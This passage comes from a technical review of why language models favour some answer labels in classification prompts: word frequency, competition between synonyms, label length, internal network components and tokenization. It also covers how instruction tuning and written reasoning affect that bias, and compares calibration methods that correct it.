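Word frequency's 7 correct predictions out of 14 are also only an indirect test of template bias, because the answers were given after demonstrations, which can reverse the model's initial preference. Llama-3, for instance, favoured "wet" over "dry" by 2.07 in log-odds without demonstrations but answered "dry" with them. Even if the template alone always favoured the more common word, frequency would have predicted only about three quarters of the answers. In that case, seven or fewer correct predictions out of 14 would occur about one time in 25. The result is therefore evidence against a strong frequency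 effect, but it comes from few cases.

Guo and Yuan's follow-up with three new label pairs is more direct, because it compares word frequency with the bare slot's preference, measured without demonstrations. Frequency predicted the preference poorly. In seven of the nine combinations of model and label pair that collapsed, the bare slot favoured the less common word. For example, four of the five models settled on "old" over "new". But nine combinations from three pairs amount to very few independent observations.

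Guo and Yuan also tested sets of four labels. Without demonstrations, five of seven models gave "west" the highest probability among the four compass directions, and five of seven preferred "strong" to "weak", "fast" and "slow". The researchers suggest that frequency causes these preferences, citing the agreement between models of different designs. But models trained on similar text would also agree about which words tend to follow "Answer:", so the agreement doesn't show which of the two rows of the table applies.

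The two papers suggest that word frequency contributes to the lean but poorly predicts which label a template will favour in any one pair. Frequency may matter more when labels differ widely in how common they are, as 14 topic names probably do, than for pairs of everyday opposites. Both papers use word counts from text as a whole, but a count of how often each label follows the template's words would be closer to what the model learned.

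### Probability split between wordings

A label word can also lose probability to other words that mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model may give much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", which can then get a lower probability than "Puddle".

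The same can happen with a sentiment template. Suppose the model gives favourable words a total probability of 0.40, with 0.10 on "Positive" and the rest on "Good", "Great" and lowercase "positive". It gives unfavourable words 0.20, all of it on "Negative". Favourable words are together twice as likely as unfavourable ones, but "Negative" is twice as likely as "Positive", so comparing only these two label words gives log-odds of −0.69 for a good review instead of 0.69.

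Adding up the probabilities of all the synonyms would solve this, but nobody has a complete list of them. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each option's probability by its probability after a short, neutral piece of the prompt:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral ending)

For the bath question, the neutral ending is "? the answer is:". In an invented example, "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the ending alone, so its score is 200. "Puddle" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, so its score is only 10. The paper calls the logarithm of this score domain conditional pointwise mutual information. With fixed labels such as Positive and Negative, the denominator is close to the label's probability when the slot is empty, so the division removes a general preference for a word, whether it comes from frequency or from a lack of synonyms.

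Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions to test whether competition between wordings causes errors. In the original version, the model chooses whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 wrongly gave "it was crowded" a higher probability. The reversed version puts each option first, as in "It was 3 AM so", and compares how likely "the bar closed" is after each. The model scores the same words both times, so different wordings cannot compete.

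In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the option's log probability from about −16 to −20, even though the meaning hardly changed. In the reversed version, the log probability was about −12 for both wordings.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason raw probabilities do worse than their normalised score, but their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Across eight models, reversing the questions, which removes the competition, raised the accuracy of raw probabilities by 0.7 percentage points on average and lowered it for three models. Using the normalised score on the original questions raised accuracy by 2.9 points. If competition were the main problem, reversing the questions should have helped about as much as the normalised score did. The reversed sentences are less natural, though, and this may have hidden part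 of the gain.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition cannot matter at all. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. The label is therefore safe whenever

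probability outside the options < gap between the top two options

The cinema review fails this test because its label words had probabilities of 0.24 and 0.06, a gap of 0.18, while the other words had 0.70. Zero-shot templates that leave most of the probability on other words will often fail it too. A failure shows that synonyms could have changed the label, but does not prove that they did.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt and adding one demonstration was enough to pass the test in most cases. But listing the options substantially reduced accuracy for two of their six models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3. Moving probability onto the label words therefore removes one possible source of error but does not ensure that the model divides that probability correctly among them.

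### Labels of several tokens

Each extra token in a label lowers its probability, so longer labels start at a disadvantage. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows this effect with Llama 3.1 8B, which sorted questions from Yahoo into ten topics without demonstrations. The model predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

The usual remedy is to average over the tokens, and it creates a new bias. Once a model has produced "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, so the later tokens raise the average without showing that the topic fits. The following numbers are invented:

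| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Business & Finance | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.21 |

The average is the geometric mean, which for three tokens is the cube root of the product. "Health" is ahead by a factor of five when scored by the product, but "Business & Finance" is ahead by a factor of four when scored by the average. In the Yahoo test, averaging spread the predictions more evenly across lengths, but the model predicted "Business & Finance" too often.

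Label length cannot explain a bias towards one of two single-token labels. Guo and Yuan also applied length-corrected scores to 28 combinations of model and label pair, 18 of which had labels of unequal length. The model had collapsed onto one label in 15 of the 28 combinations, and the correction fixed none of them.

### Reading the layers

Researchers have also looked for the bias inside the network. A language model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text, and each layer in its stack adds to the values in that vector. The output layer then compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary to compute that token's logit.

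The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the vector from an intermediate layer. Guo and Yuan used it on three models with ten label pairs and eight demonstrations. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the difference between the two labels' logits stayed near zero through the middle layers and grew only at the end, peaking between layers 29 and 32 of 32.

In LLaDA-Base, the difference appeared late for "positive" and "negative", but it was already large at layer 0 for four other pairs, including "circle" and "square". At layer 0, the model has not yet combined the vector in the answer position with the surrounding words, so that vector represents only the blank to be filled. Neither the template nor the demonstrations can have caused this part of the difference, so it must come from the label words' own stored vectors and the model's representation of a blank.

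A value near zero in a middle layer may mean that no preference exists there, or that it exists in a form the output layer cannot yet decode. These readings are also only observations, so they cannot show that a part of the network causes the preference. To show that, researchers have to change that part and see whether the preference changes.

### Removing the parts that favour a label

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, took both approaches with Llama-2 7B. Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. The output of the feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

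output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Unlike the weights m, the vectors v do not depend on the input, so applying the output layer to them can show which words each vector favours before the model has received any text.

Zhou and colleagues picked the vectors that strongly favour a label word and added up their logits for that word. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model predicted "positive" more often on film reviews without demonstrations. Both gaps were wider for "good" and "bad". For "satisfied" and "disappointed", they were reversed, with "disappointed" having the higher total and being predicted more often. This fits the idea that the network stores a preference for certain words, but it is a correlation across three word pairs.

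In their second step, they searched for vectors and attention heads that favour one label by nearly the same amount whatever the input, and switched them off. With one demonstration per class, average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 67.1% to 70.5%, and accuracy on film reviews rose from 87.2% to 94.5%. They also report gains without demonstrations on three datasets. The search used 20 labelled examples per class and chose the settings that best balanced the average label logits, so more balanced predictions were to be expected. This choice did not guarantee higher accuracy, so the accuracy gains are better evidence that these parts had been distorting the labels.

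No single part of the model seems to be responsible for the bias. On film reviews, switching off either the vectors or the heads alone gave 94.2% accuracy. On sorting questions by type, switching off the vectors made almost no difference, while switching off the heads raised accuracy from 72.9% to 80.7%. Some of those heads may matter only when the prompt has demonstrations. One head that Zhou and colleagues examined gave most weight to the last demonstration, whatever its label, which is a source of recency bias, not template bias.

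One attention head, found in a zero-shot test, consistently favoured the first option on four-option science questions, even when the order of the options changed. The model also had a stored preference for the letter A. Since A normally labels the first option, the two preferences add up.

### Parts that encode word frequency

Other researchers have found parts of the network that follow word frequency directly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied a fixed vector b that GPT-2 adds just before it computes the logits. Because b is the same for every prompt, its effect on the log-odds of two labels is constant:

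log-odds = part that depends on the prompt + b · (v_Positive − v_Negative)

Here v_Positive and v_Negative are the stored vectors of the two label words, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In this example, the bias shifts every input by exactly the same amount.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the number that b adds to each word's logit had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues then removed b and measured how far the model's average predictions were from the frequencies in its training text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

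| GPT-2 model | With b | Without b |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

This intervention shows that b pushes the small model toward common words. It has little effect in the larger models, yet with b in place their predictions are as close to word frequency as the small model's, so that closeness must come mostly from other parts of those models.

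When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the small model further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between b's effect and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The text a model is trained on can therefore change which words b favours.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found single neurons with a similar role in the last layer of Pythia 410M, a small model whose training text is public. Such a neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If Positive is three times as common as Negative and the neuron adds half the log frequency to each logit, the log-odds of Positive over Negative rise by half of log 3, or 0.55.

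Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons through an intervention, fixing each one at its average activity and measuring the change in the model's predictions. In a related correlation, the less certain the model was about the next token, the closer its predictions were to plain word frequencies. If this also holds for classification templates, predictions could be closer to word frequencies with an empty slot than with a real review, because an empty slot gives the model little to go on. That would be one reason for the model to lean differently in the two cases.

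The neurons can also favour rare words. Stolfo and colleagues closely studied one that, when more active, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. A network containing neurons with opposite effects does not necessarily favour the more common of two labels.

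Neither paper tested label words in a classification template, and both used models that are small by current standards. They show that networks contain parts that could produce a frequency-based bias, but not how much of any template's bias comes from those parts.

### One space after the colon

Removing the space after "Answer:" reversed which label Guo and Yuan's template favoured. Without that space, the natural next token is "positive" with a space in front. With it, the label has to be "positive" without a leading space, which is a separate vocabulary entry with its own frequency and stored vector. That token also rarely follows a lone space in training text. The space can therefore change both the bias from the label words and the bias from the template's wording. Guo and Yuan give no figures for the version with the space and do not say which of these changes caused the reversal.

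How the space before an answer letter is tokenized can affect accuracy even when the visible text stays the same. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested models without demonstrations on a large multiple-choice exam and changed only whether the space was part of the letter's token. All the models were more accurate when the token included the space. Whether Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first also depended on the tokenization. For most models, including the space in the token brought the probabilities they assigned to their answers closer to their actual accuracy, with up to a fourfold improvement for Gemma 3 4B.

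## Model size, instruction tuning and written reasoning

Much of the evidence on causes comes from old or small models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Later models are larger, and most have had instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Both changes improve classification, but their effect on label bias depends partly on how researchers measure that bias.

### More even accuracy, less even probabilities

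Reif and Schwartz tested ten models on 279 tasks, including sentiment analysis, toxic language detection and multiple-choice questions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B. Every prompt contained an instruction and 0 to 16 demonstrations.

For Llama-2 with two demonstrations or none, the relative standard deviation of class accuracies (RSD) was at least 0.6, and about 0.9 for base models. The other models showed similar trends. For a task with two equally common classes and 50% overall accuracy, an RSD of 0.6 means class accuracies of 80% and 20%, and 0.9 means 95% and 5%. Eight demonstrations lowered the RSD to around 0.4, and adding more hardly helped.

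BiasScore, the distance between the average label probabilities and an equal split, reached 0.25 without demonstrations. Instruction tuning usually lowered the RSD but often raised BiasScore. The exact figures that Reif and Schwartz give are for prompts with eight demonstrations:

| Model | RSD, base | RSD, tuned | BiasScore, base | BiasScore, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.077 | 0.141 |
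| Llama-2 13B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.088 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.064 | 0.085 |

Both changes can happen at once because tuning can strengthen the model's response to evidence and its lean together. Suppose a base model leans toward Positive by 0.2 in log-odds, and a review adds or subtracts only 0.1. After tuning, the lean is 2 and a review adds or subtracts 3. These invented numbers give:

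| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, favourable review | 0.3 | 5 |
| Log-odds, unfavourable review | 0.1 | −1 |
| Probability of Positive, favourable review | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Probability of Positive, unfavourable review | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| RSD | 1.00 | 0 |
| BiasScore | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The base model labels both reviews Positive by a small margin, so its average probabilities stay near 0.50. The tuned model labels both reviews correctly, but its bias toward one label is ten times as large. It is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only labels, though anyone using its probabilities has to account for the larger bias.

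Reif and Schwartz offer the explanation that tuned and larger models become more confident about some classes than others, but can't tell whether the extra confidence is in correct answers, wrong ones or both.

The improvement in Llama-2's RSD may be exaggerated, because the tuned versions may have been trained on some of the test tasks. About 20% of the examples in one collection used for tuning came from the same source as those tasks. Mistral's RSD also improved, but by less.

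### Uneven answers after two examples

Bhatt and Ivanova looked at which answers newer models choose before any correction. They tested 12 models, the base and tuned versions of Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 in two sizes each, up to 70 billion parameters. The prompts for these results contained an instruction and two demonstrations, so the results don't measure zero-shot template bias.

All 12 models leaned moderately toward "No" on yes-or-no questions. The demonstrations for these questions had one "No" answer followed by one "Yes". When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, they strongly favoured "1", the code for neutral, although the two demonstrations were labelled 0 and 2. Copying the last demonstration's label therefore can't explain either lean. Answers to four-option exam questions were more even.

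Larger models and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly. Instruction tuning brought Llama3.1-8B's answer shares closer to the true shares on all ten datasets. The largest change was on a set of reading-comprehension questions, where the distance between the two fell from 0.410 to 0.131. With two equally common correct answers, this means the answer the model chose more often fell from 91% of its choices to 63%.

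Bhatt and Ivanova's finding agrees with Reif and Schwartz's RSD results. It doesn't contradict their BiasScore results, because Bhatt and Ivanova counted chosen answers rather than averaging answer probabilities.

### Yes and No in 29 models

The strongest evidence that extreme preferences survive in zero-shot prompts comes from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026), which tested 29 models on 14,320 short questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One kind of question asks whether it is true that someone might be at a party, given that they will probably be there. The correct answer is Yes, and it changes to No when the question asks whether this is false.

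The benchmark also includes faulty inferences, such as concluding from "might" that something is probable. Combining valid and faulty inferences with plain and reversed questions gives four groups, with Yes correct in two and No correct in the other two. Hasan and colleagues average the accuracy within each pair and subtract:

bias = accuracy when Yes is correct − accuracy when No is correct

A model that always answers Yes scores 1, and one that always answers No scores −1. The models ran at a temperature of zero, and the researchers read only the first word of the answer. These are some of the results, with accuracies in per cent:

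| Model | Plain question, Yes correct | Plain question, No correct | Reversed question, Yes correct | Reversed question, No correct | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 16.0 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 90.5 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 1.4 | +0.82 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0 | 99.3 | 1.6 | 79.7 | −0.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 23.9 | 71.0 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 76.2 | −0.25 |
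| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 37.2 | 76.1 | −0.20 |

Qwen3 0.6B and DeepSeek-R1 14B answered Yes to nearly everything, which can't be seen from their overall accuracies of 54.8% and 47.7%. Hasan and colleagues therefore also report a "competence floor", the lower of the two accuracies in the formula. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.50, the score expected from a coin flip. Ten did so when only plain questions were counted, so reversed wording is not the main reason for the low scores.

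For the strongest models, the evidence of a label preference is weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B were about equally accurate on both kinds of plain question. Their negative scores come from reversed questions about faulty inferences, where the benchmark expects Yes but No can be a reasonable answer. For example, if Savir might come to the party, it doesn't follow that he probably will, but that doesn't make the conclusion false. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% when asked whether the conclusion was valid or invalid, which avoids this problem, and 85% to 88% when asked directly about truth, correctness or probability.

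The relationship between model size and bias varied by family. In Qwen3, the magnitude of the bias fell from 0.84 in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest, though it rose between some sizes. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 showed weaker trends in the same direction. In DeepSeek-R1, the bias appeared to grow with size, but the smallest version gave neither Yes nor No 61.5% of the time, which limits how high its score can go. Its remaining answers were almost all Yes.

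Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 normally write out their thinking before they answer. To get direct answers, Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and set OpenAI's gpt-oss models to their lowest reasoning level. The results therefore show that reasoning models can have extreme preferences when they answer immediately, but not how they behave in normal use.

### The words a fixed label set leaves out

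Restricting a model to fixed labels can also make it look more certain than it is. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, call this "renormalization bias". If a model gives some of its probability to "thrilling" but the permitted labels are Joy and Sadness, rescaling the probabilities of those two labels discards the information "thrilling" provides about the text.

Their alternative, Semantic Softmax, takes the 50 likeliest tokens and lets each one count toward the labels it resembles. Resemblance is the cosine similarity between the tokens' stored vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A token counts toward a label only if the similarity is above 0.8:

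weight = similarity − 0.8, or zero if this is negative

score of a label = sum over tokens of probability × weight

Rescaling the scores so that they sum to one gives the new label probabilities. For example, suppose a model gives "Positive" 0.30, "Negative" 0.02, "Good" 0.10 and "Bad" 0.20. Ordinary rescaling gives Positive 0.30 / 0.32, or 0.94. If each synonym has a similarity of 0.9 to its own label and no token counts toward the opposite label, the scores are:

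Positive: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.070

Negative: 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.024

The new probability of Positive is 0.070 / 0.094, or 0.74.

Badhe and colleagues tested Semantic Softmax on Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, using Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions and comments whose toxicity people disagreed about. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Qwen, Semantic Softmax reduced this error from 0.574 to 0.069 on emotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on toxicity. People gave one comment wishing for the end of the NFL an average toxicity rating of 0.60, compared with 0.91 from the standard method and 0.80 from Semantic Softmax.

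Pulling every probability toward the middle could also reduce overconfidence, and the paper does not compare Semantic Softmax with such a method. But such a method would not improve a two-label model's ranking of comments by toxicity. Semantic Softmax did improve Qwen's ranking, raising the chance that a toxic comment scores above a harmless one from 0.784 to 0.882. The synonyms therefore seem to add useful information, at least in these two small models.

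Dropping synonyms leaves the odds between the labels unchanged if the favourable and unfavourable synonyms have the same probability ratio as "Positive" and "Negative". Including them may not remove template bias, because a template that favours "Positive" may also favour "Good". Badhe and colleagues did not test an empty input.

### When the model reasons first

If a model writes out its reasoning, the label probabilities at the end depend on what it has just written. After a paragraph concluding that a review is favourable, Positive may have a probability of 0.99. Another run on the same review could reach the opposite conclusion and give 0.02. The overall probability is an average over every piece of reasoning r that the model might write:

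P(label | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(label | prompt, r)

Nobody can list every r, so the user has to estimate this average by repeated sampling. Users can do the same when a model's provider hides the probabilities. In January 2025, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the models with hidden probabilities.

The sampling temperature must be above zero. At zero, a model that gives Positive a probability of 0.51 would normally answer Positive every time, and 50 runs would look like a complete preference. Even at a normal temperature, Negative could have a probability of nearly 6% and still not appear in 50 runs, so the user can only say that the log-odds of Positive are probably above 2.8. A reasoning model might also reply that there is no review to classify. These replies need a separate count, because dropping them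 could leave an estimate of the bias based on only a few answers.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably remove position bias. It reduced the effect of answer position for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested on exam questions. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that it increased the effect in three of four models with eight or nine billion parameters. For Llama 3.1, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 when the model explained itself before choosing. For Qwen 3, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. The results could differ because exam questions have a correct answer for the reasoning to find, while questions about economic preferences may not.

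A model can also return to its first answer after reasoning. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly and then again with full reasoning. With reasoning, it repeated 26% of its initially wrong answers on a broad exam and 62% on a set of narrative puzzles. A model ten times the size repeated 32% and 59%. Some of these answers would match by chance, and a wrong first answer may reflect a hard question rather than a label preference. Still, the results give little reason to assume that reasoning is independent of the first answer.

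### Recent models with nothing to judge

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that gave the leading commercial models a zero-shot template with a content-free input. Guo and Yuan did this with recent open models, but only ones with eight or nine billion parameters. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the test sentence with "N/A" for several Qwen3 models, including one that reasons, but left the demonstrations in the prompt. *ABCD* (2026) gave Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B nonsense questions, but its prompts also included demonstrations, five in each.

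The closest match among studies of commercial models is Satla and Nagaraj's *Labels, Sources and Routes* (November 2026). They asked 59 model versions, up to GPT-5.6, to choose between options such as ZK, MP, RV and QT. They told the models in the prompt that the labels were arbitrary, so no choice was better than another. They repeated each request 50 times, varying the order of the options, and kept a test only if at least 40 answers were usable.

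The choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. They were uneven in 55% of tests with arbitrary codes and 78% of tests with familiar words, which suggests that meaning or familiarity adds to the preference. One version of Cohere's Command chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers. Grok 3 chose whichever option came first all 50 times. Satla and Nagaraj requested a temperature of zero, so these counts show how consistent a preference was but may exaggerate the underlying probabilities.

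Newer versions sometimes had weaker preferences. On the same 12 tests with familiar words, the average distance from an equal split was 0.434 for GPT-5.4 and 0.303 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models are mostly missing from the results because GPT-5 gave only 11 usable answers out of 2,250, and o1 gave two. Missing replies, unsupported settings and wrongly formatted answers can all cause low counts, so these counts are not evidence that the models lack a preference.

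Satla and Nagaraj also checked whether versions with stronger arbitrary preferences changed their answers more often when the options in real reasoning questions got new labels. Across 17 versions, the correlation was 0.04, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.33. A strong preference shown when there is nothing to judge may therefore matter little once a question supplies clear evidence, though 17 versions are too few to rule out a moderate link.

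## Correcting label probabilities

The cinema review has log-odds of 1.39 for Positive, and its template gives 2.20 when the slot holds nothing informative. The usual correction subtracts the template's figure:

corrected log-odds = log-odds for the text − reference value = 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81

Dividing each label probability by the one measured on the content-free inputs has the same effect:

Positive: 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89

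Negative: 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.00

Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.31 and 0.69, so the label changes to Negative. Most people would call "A slow start, but I left the cinema happy" a favourable review, so the correction has probably replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These numbers are invented, but real corrections can cause the same error if the reference value is too large for the texts being classified.

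Most published corrections have this form and differ mainly in where the reference value comes from:

| Correction | Source of the reference value | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Strings such as "N/A" | A few extra runs of the model |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | About 50 unlabelled texts and 20 extra runs |
| Batch calibration | Average scores on real texts | A batch of unlabelled texts |
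| Prior matching | Average probabilities on real texts | Unlabelled texts and the class shares, or a guess at them |
| RBCorr | Average scores on a balanced sample | About 100 labelled texts |

With two labels, subtracting a fixed value from the log-odds only moves the cut-off. For example, subtracting 2.20 from every review's log-odds is the same as requiring an original probability above 0.90 for Positive. The ranking of the reviews doesn't change, so if the model ranks an unfavourable review above a favourable one, no fixed value can give both the right label.

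### Two meanings of "calibration"

Zhao and colleagues chose the word "calibration" by analogy with zeroing an instrument. They say in a footnote that their goal differs from the usual one in statistics, which is to match confidence to accuracy. In that usual sense, about 80% of the reviews given a 0.80 probability of being favourable should be favourable.

Favouring neither label and giving probabilities that match outcomes are separate goals, and a model can meet one without the other. Suppose that, on a balanced set of reviews, a model gives Positive a probability of 0.99 for half of them and 0.01 for the other half, and gets a quarter of each half wrong. It favours neither label, but it is far too confident, because it is right only 75% of the time. Now suppose another model's probabilities match the outcomes on a site where 80% of reviews are favourable, and it also gives Positive 0.80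 for the input "N/A". Contextual calibration would change every 0.80 to 0.50, although 80% of the reviews given that score are favourable.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides the log-odds by a positive number chosen on labelled data. Dividing by 2 lowers the cinema review's log-odds from 1.39 to 0.69, and the probability from 0.80 to 0.67. The sign of the log-odds stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot change the predicted label when there are only two.

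*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) combines the two operations. For two labels, its correction amounts to

corrected log-odds = w × log-odds + b

The intercept b mainly corrects a preference that is the same for every text, and the slope w corrects errors that depend on the text. Logistic regression on labelled examples can estimate both. All the corrections in the table above leave w at 1. With two labels and a positive slope, the formula still applies a single cut-off, at −b/w. The slope therefore improves the probabilities, but a well-chosen reference value could produce the same labels. A negative slope reverses the model's ranking, which helps only if that ranking was backwards.

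### Content-free strings

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, takes its reference from strings such as "N/A":

score(y) = P(y | text) / P(y | content-free input)

The model's answer is the label with the highest score. In the original paper, the formula is softmax(Wp + b), where p is the list of label probabilities, W divides each by its content-free value, and b is zero. The softmax doesn't change which label scores highest, but it does change the probabilities. For the cinema review, it would turn the scores of 0.89 and 2.00 into 0.25 and 0.75, whereas rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.31 and 0.69. Rescaling is better when probabilities are needed as well as labels, because only it matches the subtraction in log-odds.

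The results for the largest GPT-3 model, with no demonstrations, were often striking:

| Task | Number of labels | Uncorrected accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| Question types | 6 | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Textual entailment (CB) | 3 | 30.4% | 48.2% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 2 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 71.6% | 75.8% |

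The average rose from 45.5% to 62.1%. The score on RTE, where the model decides whether one text implies another, stayed at 57.8%, which is not far above chance. A correction can't help much if the model hardly tells the two classes apart. A GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters improved on all six tasks, and its average rose from 43.1% to 51.9%. Each figure comes from a single template, so the table can't show how much the gains depend on the template's wording.

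The same method can make results much worse. It lowered GPT-J's zero-shot score from 56.0 to 30.9 on the Twitter posts used by Fei and colleagues. With two demonstrations in the prompt, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 10 to 14 percentage points on the exam questions used by Bhatt and Ivanova.

On the humanities questions, the distance between how often the model chose each answer and how often that answer was correct rose from 0.125 to 0.534, so the correction created a much larger preference than the one it was supposed to remove. The model's instruction-tuned version lost only 0.3 to 1.7 points.

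Labels with several tokens need an extra step. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* first adjusts each label's probability for length, on both the real input and the content-free inputs, and then divides the first result by the second. In the earlier example, "Health" averaged 0.05 per token and "Business & Finance" 0.21. If the content-free averages are 0.04 and 0.30, the scores are 1.25 and 0.70, so "Health" is chosen. Later tokens that are easy to predict raise both the numerator and the denominator, so much of their effect cancels.

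### Random words from the task

Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with a jumble of words from the texts themselves. Fei and colleagues pool the words of the unlabelled texts, draw as many at random as an average text contains, and run the template on the result. They repeat this 20 times and average:

reference(y) = (1/20) × Σ P(y | random text j)

score(y) = P(y | text) / reference(y)

For the posts where random words gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, the reference in log-odds is 2.94. Subtracting this from a post's log-odds of 2.00 for "hate" gives −0.94, which lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.28. Random English words favored neither label, so using them as the reference would have left the probability at 0.88.

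This raised GPT-J's score on the Twitter posts to 65.9. The zero-shot evidence is broader for RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in blanks. Its macro-F1, averaged over 24 datasets, was 37.5 without correction, 38.1 after contextual calibration and 48.8 with the random words. Contextual calibration lowered the score on 13 of the datasets, while the random words raised it on 23 and lowered it on none.

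Most of those datasets contain single texts. The method does worse on pairs, where jumbled words can suggest a relation between the two texts that isn't there. It has also failed on newer models, as the next comparison shows.

### Averages over real texts

Batch calibration takes its reference from the texts that need labels. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced it, average each label's log probability over a batch of M texts and subtract the result. For two labels, this is

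corrected log-odds = log-odds for the text − (1/M) × Σ log-odds for text i

Estimating the template's bias by averaging label probabilities over the texts being classified takes no extra runs, since the model has to score those texts anyway. About ten texts were enough for good results with PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023. When texts arrive in a stream, the user can update a running average with each new batch.

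One drawback is that a text's label can depend on the other texts in its batch. In a batch with average log-odds of 2.00, the cinema review has corrected log-odds of −0.61 and is labelled Negative. In a batch of gloomier reviews with an average of 0.80, the same review has corrected log-odds of 0.59 and stays Positive. This may be hard to defend when explaining a decision to the person it affects. Computing the reference value once and keeping it fixed avoids the problem, provided the later texts resemble the earlier ones.

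Without demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues compared the corrections on 13 tasks, 12 of which involve two or more texts. Two of the test sets are tiny, with 56 and 100 items, and they have a large effect on the averages:

| Correction | Average accuracy, 13 tasks | Average without the two smallest test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| Contextual calibration | 59.4% | 58.9% |
| Domain-context calibration | 58.9% | 56.4% |
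| Batch calibration | 64.1% | 61.6% |

The apparent harm from contextual calibration comes entirely from those two sets. On the other 11, its gains and losses roughly cancel out. Correcting with random words from the task still does worse than no correction. Batch calibration is the only method ahead in both columns, but only by one to three points, and the results come from a single run on one model.

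Batch calibration clearly lowered accuracy on four tasks (the paraphrase sets MRPC and QQP, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and CB), all of which have one class that is much more common than another. It raised accuracy on seven tasks with even or nearly even classes, including a gain from 39.8% to 50.0% on one set of difficult inference problems. This pattern is expected, because the method treats the whole average of the label probabilities as bias. It is also a reason for caution about results from test sets with equal classes, such as the one on which Guo and Yuan found that batch calibration rebalanced every collapsed case.

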